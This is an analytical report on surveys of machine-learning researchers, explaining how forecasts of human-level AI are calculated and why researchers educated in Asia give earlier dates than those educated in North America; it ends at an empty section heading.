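# Why AI researchers educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those educated in North America

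## What the surveys ask and how a group's date is calculated

In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the group who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 30 years, while the group who took theirs in North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years. The survey was the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series from AI Impacts, a research project that studies the arrival and effects of advanced AI. More rounds followed in 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2019, a separate team that included two members of the 2016 team asked similar questions of a similar population.

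To calculate each group's date, analysts fit a curve to the three numbers each respondent gives, then average the curves of everyone in the group. The wording of the question, the form of the answer and the method of averaging can each shift the date by years, sometimes by decades, so the two groups' dates are hard to interpret without knowing how they were calculated.

### The event to forecast

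Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked most of their respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. They were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The 2016 team modelled this definition on one from an earlier survey but made it more demanding. The earlier definition required only a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

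A smaller group of respondents was asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Before answering, they estimated automation dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) and thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. The 2016 respondents as a whole put the 50% date for HLMI 45 years away and the 50% date for full automation of labor 122 years away, even though the two events are close to identical on paper, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

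That difference has stayed above sixty years in later rounds, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, says its cause is unknown. The job questions that come before the full automation question may contribute, as may the instruction to assume undisrupted science, which came only with the HLMI question. Whatever the cause, it would be worthless to compare one region's date for HLMI with another's date for full automation.

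The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), asked its new respondents about "human-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. For the list of tasks, it pointed them to O\*NET, a standard dataset of the tasks that make up current occupations. This definition is easier to meet than the 2016 survey's, because up to a tenth of tasks can stay with people, machines need only beat the median worker, and they need not be cheap. Even so, the 50% date was 2060, two years later than the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues got when they processed the 2016 answers in the same way. Researchers may have grown more cautious in those three years by just enough to offset the easier definition, but it seems at least as likely that many of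 them paid little attention to the definition and answered a vaguer question about "human-level AI".

### Two ways of asking for the same thing

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, answer a fixed-probabilities question, estimating how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answer a fixed-years question, estimating the chance that HLMI will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gives three points on a curve showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time. A consistent forecaster would give compatible answers to both questions.

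Researchers asked about fixed years have given later dates than those asked about fixed probabilities in every round where analysts compared the two forms. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median reply to the fixed-probabilities question put a 50% chance 40 years away, while the median reply to the fixed-years question gave only a 30% chance by then. The effect was larger in 2023, when Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away for people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for people given fixed years. Nobody has established which form yields better forecasts, so the ESPAI teams pool the answers to both.

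Changing the form of the question doubles the waiting time, an effect comparable in size to the regional gap. But this is unlikely to explain the gap, because respondents are assigned a form at random. Two groups of sixty or seventy people might still be split somewhat unevenly between the forms, so the 2016 analysts included the form of the question as a variable when they tested for regional differences.

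In the 2016 questionnaire, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the fixed-years question on HLMI used 10, 20 and 40 years, and the questions on occupations and full automation used 10, 20 and 50. The 2017 paper and its journal version, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), list 10, 25 and 50 instead. On its results page, AI Impacts calls the 40 a typo. AI Impacts (2022) kept it in that year's questionnaire, and the 2023 team kept it on purpose so that the rounds would stay comparable.

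Because of the slip, people given the fixed-years question gave no opinion about any date more than 40 years away. If their probabilities were still below 50% at 40 years, the date at which they reach 50% is extrapolated from the fitted curve, so a figure like 74 years depends partly on that extrapolation.

### From three answers to a curve

The curve comes from the gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times. Two numbers fix its form. The shape, k, governs whether the chance of arrival in a given year starts low and builds up or stays level from the beginning; the scale, θ, stretches the whole curve along the time axis. With k = 1 the result is the exponential curve, under which an event that has not yet happened is always equally likely to happen in the coming year. With k = 2 the probability of arrival within t years is

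F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ).

For each respondent, the analysts use least squares to choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

In 2016, the median answers from the fixed-probabilities group were 15, 40 and 100 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances. For a respondent who gave those answers, a gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 24 fits fairly well, giving 13%, 50% and 92% at those dates. The median answers from the fixed-years group were 1% in 10 years, 10% in 20 and 30% in 40. For a respondent who gave those answers, a curve with k = 2 and θ = 36.5 gives 3%, 10% and 30%. This second curve reaches 50% after about 61 years, though the respondent gave no probability for that date.

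The method also cannot represent a person who thinks HLMI may never come, because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. Zhang and colleagues warn that this especially affects the far end of the curves.

### From many curves to one date

To get a group's forecast, the ESPAI analysts average the probabilities that the members' curves give for each future year. These averages form the aggregate forecast, and the year in which it crosses 50% is the group's 50% date. The figures of 30 years for Asia and 74 years for North America were calculated this way, from 68 curves for Asia and 64 for North America.

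Averaging probabilities gives a very different answer from averaging dates, for example when a group has two members with exponential curves whose 50% dates are 10 and 100 years away.

| Years from now | First member | Second member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |

The mean of the two dates is 55 years, but the averaged curve crosses 50% at about 26 years. The first member is nearly sure that HLMI will have arrived by then, which raises the average to 50% even though the second member doubts it.

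Averaging curves instead of dates limits the effect of one extreme answer. Some people write "never" in reply to a fixed-probabilities question, and in the 2023 round Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years for them. One such entry would ruin an average of dates. In an average of curves, any number that large adds a probability of about zero to every year of interest. These answers still make the group's date later. If a fifth of a group answers "never", the rest must reach an average of 62.5% before the whole group reaches 50%. A late group date can therefore mean that most people expect later dates or that a minority are firm sceptics, and readers can't tell which from the date alone.

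Zhang and colleagues used another method for the 2019 survey. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers as before, but then took the median of all the shape parameters and, separately, the median of all the scale parameters, and drew one curve from those two medians. The resulting curve may not match any respondent's, since the two medians can come from different people. The researchers cite evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts, and it is less sensitive to outliers.

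For example, three people might have exponential curves with 50% dates of 10, 30 and 100 years. The median-of-parameters method gives a group date of 30 years, and the averaged curve gives about 28. If the most sceptical person's date moves from 100 years to 1,000, the first method still gives 30, while the date from the averaged curve rises to about 36.

The choice between averaging and the median method has made little difference to the 50% date for all respondents together. The 2016 answers give 2061 by averaging and 2058 by the median method, and the two methods also nearly agree in the 2019 data. The choice can matter more when one group has a longer tail of sceptics than another, so a regional gap from 2019 is not strictly the same quantity as one from an ESPAI round.

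### What "region" means

Grace and colleagues looked up where each respondent took a first degree and grouped respondents by that region, using it as a stand-in for country of origin. Someone who grew up in Beijing but took a first degree in Toronto therefore counts under North America. They call the groups "Asians" and "North Americans" in their headings, which is easy to misread as describing where people live. By 2016, many of the respondents who had studied in Asia were studying or working elsewhere. A researcher with a bachelor's degree from Beijing and a post in California still counts under Asia.

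The first degree is a reasonable guide to origin because students often take it in the country where they were born. Zhang and colleagues note, however, that earlier work found it misplaces up to 20% of people. Such errors normally make the measured difference between groups smaller than the true one. If a fifth of each of two groups belonged in the other, and the misplaced people were otherwise typical of their true group, the measured difference between the two averages would be 60% of the true one. On that reasoning, a real gap by origin would be wider than the surveys show. This correction applies only if origin is what matters. If the gap instead comes from what people learned at university and from whom, the first degree is the right thing to measure and puts everyone in the correct group.

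### Reading a coefficient on log years

Besides drawing group curves, the 2016 and 2019 teams ran regressions, which estimate how much each characteristic of a respondent is associated with an earlier or later date, holding the others constant. Both teams used as the outcome the logarithm of the number of years until a respondent's own curve reaches 50%. Individual answers range from a few years to many centuries, and on a log scale the difference between 10 and 20 years counts as much as the difference between 100 and 200.

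To convert a coefficient b from such a regression into a ratio of waiting times, one calculates exp(b), the number e raised to the power b. A coefficient of 0 gives a ratio of 1, or no difference. A coefficient of 0.69 means a wait about twice as long, and −0.69 means a wait about half as long. A coefficient near zero can be read directly as a percentage, since exp(0.05) is about 1.05, or a wait 5% longer, but the coefficients these surveys report are too large for that shortcut.

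In the 2016 regression, people given fixed probabilities reported waiting times 29% shorter than people given fixed years (the coefficient is −0.34, and exp(−0.34) is 0.71). In the 2019 regression, the waiting times were 43% shorter (the coefficient is −0.570, and exp(−0.570) is 0.57). Zhang and colleagues write "57% shorter", either because they read the coefficient directly as a percentage or because they mistook the share that remains for the reduction. Their standard error of 0.195 gives a 95% range for the coefficient of roughly −0.95 to −0.19, which means waiting times between 17% and 61% shorter.

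A ratio from a regression may differ from the ratio of two group dates, even in the same survey. The 2016 group dates of 74 and 30 years have a ratio of about 2.5, which depends on how confident each group's members are and how much their forecasts differ, as the two-person example showed. The regression compares individual respondents' 50% dates. Its log scale and the robust fitting that the 2016 team used keep the most extreme dates from dominating the result.

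## What the 2016 survey found

### Who answered

Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The questionnaire was confidential and took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid for completing it. The invitation left out the survey's subject because researchers with strong views about AI might otherwise have been the most likely to reply. The team also compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not replied, and found only small differences in where the two groups came from.

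The respondents had a median career length of six years and came from 43 countries. About 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, so a few worked in both. The paper's demographic tables count 406 respondents instead of 352. The paper does not explain the difference, but the extra 54 may have started the questionnaire without finishing it.

Each person received a random subset of the questions, so the regional results come from fewer people than took the survey. The HLMI forecasts by region cover 211 respondents: 68 who studied in Asia, 64 in North America, 58 in Europe and 21 elsewhere. The comparison between Asia and North America that made the headlines therefore covers 132 people.

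### The dates by region and country

Respondents educated in Asia put a 50% chance on human-level AI within 30 years of the 2016 survey, or by 2046, while those educated in North America put it at 74 years, or 2090. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap between the two countries with the most respondents. The forecast was 28 years among people who had studied in China and 76 among those who had studied in the United States.

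The country figures mostly describe the same people as the regional figures, so they are not independent confirmation. China accounts for 36 of the 68 respondents in the Asian group, and the United States for 53 of the 64 in the North American group. But the country figures do help show that the Asian group's early date isn't confined to people educated in China. The averaged curve for the Chinese respondents crosses 50% at 28 years, so it is slightly above 50% at 30 years, when the curve for all 68 is at exactly 50%. The other 32 people, 20 of whom had studied in India, must therefore average slightly less than 50% at 30 years, which puts their own 50% date only a little later.

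The paper gives no margin of error for the 30-year or the 74-year figure, so the evidence that the gap is more than chance comes from the regression.

### The regression

The regression that Grace and colleagues ran on waiting times for HLMI includes gender, citations and seniority (years since starting a PhD) as well as region and the form of the question. Asia is the baseline, so each regional coefficient compares people who studied in that region with people who studied in Asia. Converting the coefficients gives these ratios of waiting times:

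| Region of first degree | Coefficient | Standard error | Ratio to Asia's wait | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 1.050 | 0.208 | 2.9 | 1.9 to 4.3 |
| Europe | 0.518 | 0.215 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Middle East | −0.228 | 0.371 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Other | −0.267 | 0.583 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.4 |

The North American result is very unlikely to be due to chance. The coefficient is five times its standard error, and even at the low end of the range, researchers educated in North America expect to wait nearly twice as long for human-level AI as those educated in Asia. The European result is weaker (p = 0.016) but still fairly clear.

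These ratios are valid only if the regional terms were not rescaled. The paper describes "standardized inputs", which usually means rescaling each variable by its standard deviation. If that included the regional terms, exp(1.050) would not be a ratio between regions. The standard errors suggest that the researchers rescaled only citations and seniority. The errors for the regional terms are larger for smaller groups, by about the amount expected if each term were a yes-or-no variable, and rescaling would have removed most of that pattern.

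The model predicts that a man with average citations and seniority who received the fixed-years question would expect a 50% chance of human-level AI within 38 years if he studied in Asia, 65 years if he studied in Europe and 110 years if he studied in North America. With the fixed-probabilities question, the predictions are 27, 46 and 78 years. Both North American predictions are later than the North American group's date of 74 years because that date comes from averaged curves.

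Europe is almost exactly halfway between Asia and North America on the log scale. Europeans expected to wait about 1.7 times as long as Asians, and North Americans about 1.7 times as long as Europeans. The paper reports no test of the second difference, but judging from the group sizes, its standard error should be about 0.22, making it roughly as well supported as the first. The Middle Eastern group gave dates at least as early as the Asian group's, though it was too small to be strong evidence. The 2016 data therefore fit "North Americans expect HLMI unusually late" about as well as "Asians expect it unusually early". An explanation that deals only with Asia would not account for the difference between Europe and North America.

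Researchers within each region also disagreed a great deal. The standard errors imply that a typical respondent's predicted wait for human-level AI was about three times as long, or a third as long, as the central forecast for their region. If one respondent were picked at random from each group, the one who had studied in Asia would give the later date roughly one time in four, so region of study is a poor guide to what any one researcher thinks.

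Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates. Respondents one standard deviation above average in citations gave waiting times about 10% shorter, and those equally far above average in seniority gave waiting times about 10% longer, but both estimates are smaller than their standard errors. Gender made no clear difference either, though only about 5% of respondents were women, so the survey could hardly have detected one. The gap between the Asian and North American groups remains when the regression holds citations and seniority constant, so the Asian group did not give earlier dates because its members were younger or less established.

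The regression model has no term for where respondents now live, whether they work in a company or a university, or which part of machine learning they study, though these might affect their forecasts. For example, if researchers educated in Asia were more common in a subfield where progress was fast, the regional coefficient would include the effect of the subfield. Nothing in the paper suggests that this was so, but the regression cannot rule it out.

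### The gap job by job

Grace and colleagues also reported forecasts by region for full automation of labor and for the four occupations. The figures below are the number of years from 2016 until the forecast probability reaches 50%, and the ratio in the last column is calculated from them.

| Event | Asia | Europe | North America | North America minus Asia | North America ÷ Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
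| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.02 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.31 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.13 |
| Full automation of labor | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.62 |

Asians gave an earlier date than North Americans for every job in the table. The paper introduces this result with the word "similarly", which suggests a gap like the one for HLMI, but for most jobs the gap is not as large. For truck drivers the difference is about five months on a forecast of ten years, and for AI researchers it is 14.6 years on a forecast of more than a century. Retail salesperson is the only job for which the ratio between the two groups' forecasts approaches the 2.5 found for HLMI.

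The order of the regions also changes from row to row. Europeans come between Asians and North Americans for retail and full automation, as they do in the HLMI regression. They gave the latest dates of the three for truck drivers and surgeons, but the earliest for AI researchers, 29 years before the Asian group and almost 44 before the North American one. If people who studied in Asia expected everything in AI to happen sooner, they should have given the earliest date for AI researchers too.

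The two smallest ratios are for truck driving, where the technology was already being tested on roads, and AI research, the only job on the list that every respondent knew first-hand. Perhaps people from different regions agree more when they have concrete evidence or experience to judge from. With only four jobs, though, this could easily be a coincidence.

Grace and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or how many people each figure is based on. Most respondents received the HLMI question instead, so the job figures probably come from a few dozen people per region. If 40 people from each region answered, and they disagreed as widely as respondents did about HLMI, a ratio would have to exceed roughly 1.7 to be distinguishable from chance. The retail ratio would pass this test, full automation would fall just short and the other three would fall far short. Answers about the jobs expected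 to be automated sooner may well have varied less, which would make the test too strict for them. All five differences point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same people answered all five questions, so the differences are not five separate pieces of evidence.

The most distant dates are also less reliable because they depend heavily on extrapolation. On the AI Impacts results page, the median reply to the fixed-years question was a 50% chance that truck drivers would be automatable within 10 years, but only a 10% chance for AI researchers within 50 years and a 3% chance for full automation. The 64-year gap for full automation, the largest in the table, is also one of the least directly measured.

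The Asian group's estimates even contradict each other. They put full automation of labor at 104.2 years and the automation of AI researchers at 109.0, although full automation of labor would include AI research. The North American and European estimates have the two events in a possible order. Some members of the Asian group may have contradicted themselves, some may have answered only one of the two questions, or the curve fitting may have distorted two dates that lie far outside the range of the answers. In any case, differences of five or ten years between dates a century away mean very little.

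Besides these jobs, the survey asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. The paper does not break those forecasts down by region, and the 24 to 52 people who considered each task were too few for a reliable comparison. Respondents expected AI to manage 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years, so a reliable breakdown would have shown whether the regional gap extended to near-term forecasts.

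### Differences between the two versions of the paper

The preprint and the journal article have the same HLMI dates by region and country and the same value for every regression coefficient. Their tables of jobs also contain the same numbers, but in the preprint as revised in May 2018, Grace and colleagues mislabel three rows. They label the row with a gap of 0.4 years "retail salesperson", the row with 9.6 years "truck driver" and the row with 10.2 years "surgeon".

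The journal's labels are correct. According to the abstract, which is the same in both versions, respondents as a whole expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, work in retail by 2031 and work as a surgeon by 2053. The preprint's labels contradict this by putting the automation of surgeons at 10 to 20 years away and that of truck drivers at 31 to 46. Anyone who uses the preprint's job figures will therefore mistake the near-agreement on truck driving for near-agreement on retail work.

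The journal article also compares the results with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, who put a very similar question to a broader range of experts. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2065 among his roboticists and 2061 among his AI experts, against 2057 among the machine-learning researchers who received the fixed-probabilities question in 2016. In a footnote, Grace and colleagues call this difference between branches of the field tiny compared with the one between Asians and North Americans, who were grouped by where they had studied.

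### What the authors and early commentators said about the cause

The 2016 team did not explain the gap. The paper mentions the gap in the abstract and gives it a section, but that section only describes the difference and cautions about using first degrees as a sign of origin. The closing discussion is about whether experts can forecast AI, and it does not return to regional differences.

In *Some survey results!*, the blog post that announced the findings, Grace (2017) listed the gap among the most interesting results but didn't suggest a cause either. She was also surprised that the forecasts were later than in previous surveys, but in that case she thought the stricter definition of HLMI might be part of the reason.

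The post also reports that more than half of the respondents chose "not much" when asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Many of them therefore did not know how widely opinion varied, and may not have known that colleagues educated elsewhere expected something different. Those who did disagree were then asked why they thought that was. Their replies might have contained clues to the gap, but the results page from AI Impacts does not report them by region.

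Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, ranked the article by Grace and colleagues 16th among the most discussed of 2017. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, a list of the coverage, describes most of the pieces as summaries of the findings and names the difference between Asian and North American estimates as one of the details that writers commonly emphasized. Tech Xplore, a science news site, paid particular attention to the regional difference.

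Some commentators tried to explain other puzzles in the data. According to AI Impacts' summary of its article, MIT Technology Review was suspicious of the answer "40 years" because that is roughly when a respondent's working life would end. AI Impacts found no evidence for this explanation, and the regression doesn't support it either. If it were right, senior researchers should give shorter waits because they have fewer working years left, but the estimate for seniority is a slightly longer wait.

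Scott Alexander reviewed the paper at length on his blog, Slate Star Codex, and did not mention region. He was struck by how much the experts disagreed. Several were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100, and he concluded that AI researchers are really unsure. By a rough calculation from the regression, region explains somewhat more than a tenth of the variation in (log) waiting times, so most of the disagreement would remain if every region had the same average.

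Peter (2017), an investor who blogs under that name, came closest to a theory that might be extended to explain the gap. In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, he quoted the abstract's line about Asian respondents but was puzzled by the much later date given for full automation than for HLMI. He suggested that researchers adjust their answers to suit an audience. They might tell funders that AI will solve important problems within a researcher's career, and assure voters that it will not take their jobs until today's workers have retired. He did not apply this idea to region. For it to explain the regional gap, researchers educated in Asia would have to have different audiences in mind from those educated in North America, even though many of the former had left Asia by 2016 and might depend on the same funders.

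## Whether surveys from 2019 to 2024 found the gap again

In the surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia again gave earlier dates for human-level AI than those who had studied in North America. The gaps published since 2016 are all smaller than the 44 years found then, but they are hard to compare with the 2016 gap because the 2019 survey used an easier definition of HLMI and the 2023 figure compares Asia with all other regions combined. For 2022, the survey team reported only that the gap was statistically significant.

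### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) to take a survey, and 524 (20%) replied. The survey ran in September and October 2019. A technical error omitted questions from some of the questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. More than 200 respondents skipped the forecasting questions and a few gave unusable answers, which left 289 forecasts of HLMI.

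About 39% of the respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, 29% in Europe and 27% in North America. Only 12% worked in Asia, so at least roughly two-thirds of those educated there must have moved away. If the 289 forecasters had the same mix of backgrounds as all the respondents, about 100 had studied in Asia and about 70 in North America, slightly more than in 2016.

Besides easing the definition of HLMI, the team changed the fixed-years question to ask about 10, 20 and 50 years instead of 10, 20 and 40, so the late dates depended a little less on extrapolation.

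Zhang and colleagues used regressions to test for regional differences. One model included only region, gender and years since the first degree. A fuller model added citations, workplace (academia or industry), conference, familiarity with AI safety, the form of the question and how good or bad the respondent expected HLMI to be. North America is the baseline in both, so a negative coefficient for a region means that people who studied there expected HLMI sooner than people who studied in North America.

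| Region of first degree | Demographic model: coefficient (SE) | Ratio to North America's wait (95% range) | Full model: coefficient (SE) | Ratio to North America's wait (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | −0.472 (0.229) | 0.62 (0.40 to 0.98) | −0.495 (0.230) | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.96) |
| Europe | −0.207 (0.273) | 0.81 (0.48 to 1.39) | −0.160 (0.264) | 0.85 (0.51 to 1.43) |
| Other | 0.201 (0.658) | 1.22 (0.34 to 4.4) | 0.178 (0.651) | 1.19 (0.33 to 4.3) |

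Researchers educated in North America expected to wait about 1.6 times as long as those educated in Asia. The demographic model implies waits of about 67 years for a man who studied in North America, 55 for one who studied in Europe and 42 for one who studied in Asia. These figures assume that the analysts measured years since the degree relative to the average, which fits the size of its standard error. The estimate for Europe again falls between the other two, but it is too uncertain to distinguish from either.

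These waits are long for a survey whose overall 50% date was 41 years away. Zhang and colleagues used robust standard errors, which change the margins of error but not the estimates, so a few extremely late forecasts could still lengthen the predicted waits. The 2016 team had used a fitting method that gives such forecasts less weight. This difference in method may also explain why the standard error for the comparison between Asia and North America was slightly larger in 2019 than in 2016, even though more people gave forecasts.

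### Errors and caveats in the 2019 result

Zhang and colleagues report, citing their demographic model, that people who studied in Asia gave timelines "49% shorter" than those who studied in North America. But that model's coefficient is −0.472, and exp(−0.472) is 0.62, so the timelines are 38% shorter. Even reading the coefficient directly as a percentage would give 47%.

The 49% probably comes from reading the full model's coefficient of −0.495 as a percentage and dropping the last digit. The "57% shorter" for the fixed-probabilities question probably arose the same way. Confusing the share of the wait that remains with the share that disappears would instead have given 61% or 62% for Asia. The correct reduction in the full model is 39%, so the two models agree closely.

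The text also contradicts the results table by describing the form of the question as the only significant predictor in the full model. The table marks the Asian coefficient as significant at the 5% level as well. Dividing that coefficient by its standard error gives −2.15, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. A stricter threshold can't explain the omission, because elsewhere the researchers count a coefficient with almost the same p-value as significant.

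This error matters more than the wrong percentage. Someone who read only the text would conclude that the gap disappeared once the researchers took account of citations, workplace and the form of the question, but the coefficient became slightly larger. The 2016 regression had no term for workplace, so the gap could have reflected a difference between academia and industry. The full 2019 model includes workplace and is evidence against this, although it still has no term for subfield or for where people now live.

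A more serious concern, which Zhang and colleagues raise themselves, is that they tested many predictors at once, and with enough tests some will look significant by luck. Holm's correction reduces this risk by ranking the p-values and applying the strictest threshold, 0.05 divided by the number of tests, to the smallest. The demographic model has seven coefficients, so its smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.007. The p-value for Asia is about 0.04. The researchers state that none of their significant results would remain significant after the correction, and they ask anyone citing the results to mention this.

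The gap may still have existed in 2019, even though it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of predictors tested. The effect of question form was not significant after this correction either, yet it has appeared in every round where analysts looked for it. With 289 forecasts and so many predictors, the correction is strict enough to reject effects that are almost certainly real.

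The correction is also designed for a search through many predictors. The 2016 survey had already found that researchers educated in Asia gave earlier dates than those educated in North America, so checking whether that finding recurs takes only one test, and the 2019 result is significant at the usual 5% level. That result would be weak evidence for a regional gap on its own, but it is moderately good evidence because it checks an earlier finding.

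These errors are in the preprint of June 2022, which was still the version that the ESPAI team cited in October 2025.

### How the 2019 gap compares with the 2016 one

The estimated ratio of North American to Asian waiting times was 2.9 in the 2016 regression and 1.6 in the 2019 one. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of 1.9 to 4.3 for 2016 and roughly 1.0 to 2.6 for 2019. Comparing the 2016 coefficient with the one from the full 2019 model, which also adjusts for the form of the question, gives a p-value of about 0.07. That suggests the ratio fell but doesn't establish it.

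Part of the fall may be a statistical effect. The 2016 gap became well known because it was so large, and chance often exaggerates results that attract attention for their size. A repeat survey would then tend to find a smaller gap even if opinion had not changed. If both surveys measured the same underlying ratio, the best combined estimate is about 2.2, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 3.0.

The easier definition used in 2019 could also have narrowed the gap. It allowed machines to fail at up to a tenth of tasks and did not require them to be cheaper than people. If researchers educated in North America were more doubtful than others about the hardest tasks or about cost, this definition would have brought their predicted dates forward the most. No survey has asked the same people about both definitions and compared their answers by region.

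Zhang and colleagues also asked the 2016 respondents to forecast again under the original definition, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The matched group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. Only about 14% of those who replied again had studied in Asia, too few to show whether the 2016 respondents educated in Asia still expected early dates.

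### The 2022 round

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people chosen at random from those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, leaving the rest to another survey team. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, it received responses from 17% of them, 738 in all, some of them partial. The survey restored the 2016 definition of HLMI. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own rounds because Zhang and colleagues had reworded so many questions.

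The 461 usable forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within about 37 years. That is eight years less than in 2016, but six years had passed, so the forecast date was only about two years earlier.

In their article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace and colleagues write that people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI "significantly sooner" than people with one from North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is their only sentence on the regional gap across the whole series, and it cites an appendix of demographic comparisons. The appendix shows regional forecasts for 2023 but has no regional dates for 2022 and no test statistics for either year.

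The word "significantly" implies a rough lower limit on the 2022 gap. If the 461 forecasters had the same regional mix as those of 2023, about 180 were in the Asian group and 120 in the North American one. If their forecasts also varied about as much as those in 2016 and 2019, the ratio between the two groups' waiting times would have had to be at least 1.3 or 1.4 to reach significance. AI Impacts has published an anonymized dataset for the 2022 survey, which may allow the missing dates to be calculated if it records where respondents studied.

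### The 2023 round

The 2023 survey was much larger. Grace and colleagues wrote to 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML or one of four other leading AI venues, and offered them $50 or an equivalent reward. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the addresses that worked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the previous year's.

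Respondents from the two original conferences and those from the four added ones gave dates for a 50% chance of HLMI that were only about three months apart. The wider sample is therefore unlikely to explain why the date for all respondents moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in this one.

The appendix gives an averaged curve for each region, based on 624 people who studied in Asia, 499 in Europe, 414 in North America and 72 elsewhere. These groups are six to ten times as large as those in 2016, and the Asian group again gave the earliest forecasts. In groups this large, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If opinions varied as widely as in earlier rounds, the gap would have been significant if the North American group expected a wait only about 20% longer than the Asian group did.

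Grace and colleagues report that respondents who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from Europe, North America and other regions combined, the only figure they give for the size of the gap. It isn't directly comparable to the 44-year gap of 2016, which was between Asia and North America alone. In 2016 the Europeans fell between those two groups, and people from the smaller regions gave dates about as early as the Asian group's. Adding such people to the North Americans makes the gap smaller.

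It is also unclear whether the 11-year figure comes from the full set of forecasts or from a random sample of 369 respondents. Grace and colleagues report it in a discussion of nonresponse bias, just after a comparison that used the sample, and don't say there which they used for the figure. A figure from the sample would be much less precise, because only some of the 369 would have received the HLMI question.

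If the 11-year gap does describe the full set, it can be converted into an approximate 50% date for each group. People who studied in Asia were 39% of those with a known region, and the whole sample's 50% date was 24 years away. Assuming that the two groups' averaged curves have similar shapes on a log scale, the 50% dates would be about 18 years away for the Asia-educated group and 29 for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.6.

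The date for North America alone depends on how the Europeans answered. If the Europeans and the few people from other regions gave the same dates as the North Americans, the North American wait was also about 29 years. If the Europeans were halfway between the Asian and North American groups on a log scale, as in 2016, and people from other regions agreed with the Asian group, it was about 36 years. The North American wait in 2023 was therefore probably 11 to 18 years longer than the Asian one, or 1.6 to 2.0 times as long.

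As in 2016, neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecasts. However, these tests included only 229 and 208 people, so they could have missed an effect that would have shown up in a sample as large as the one used to compare regions.

The appendix does not divide the regional results by the form of the question, although the form alone doubled the expected wait in this round. If the regional gap appeared in only one form, it might reflect how people handle that kind of question more than what they expect from AI. The appendix also gives no regional dates for full automation of labor or the four occupations, so the uneven pattern across jobs in 2016 remains untested.

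### The 2024 round

The fourth ESPAI round took place in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. The team received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for full automation of labor was 2098.

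Portfolio's article covers the overall forecast dates, the risks that worry researchers and their views on how fast AI should develop. It does not mention where respondents studied. The survey team may have compared regions, but this report has no regional result from the 2024 round to compare with the others.

### Surveys by other teams

Surveys by other teams add little on this point. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) summarizes its results with a single median for all respondents, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. When the 2016 team's journal article discusses Toby Walsh's 2017 survey, it compares branches of the field, not regions. Zhang and colleagues list a survey by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues among those that asked questions similar to theirs, but cite only the 2016 survey as a precedent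 for their regional finding. This is weak evidence that the other surveys had not reported a regional comparison, and none of the three is known to give dates by region.

### Whether the gap shrank

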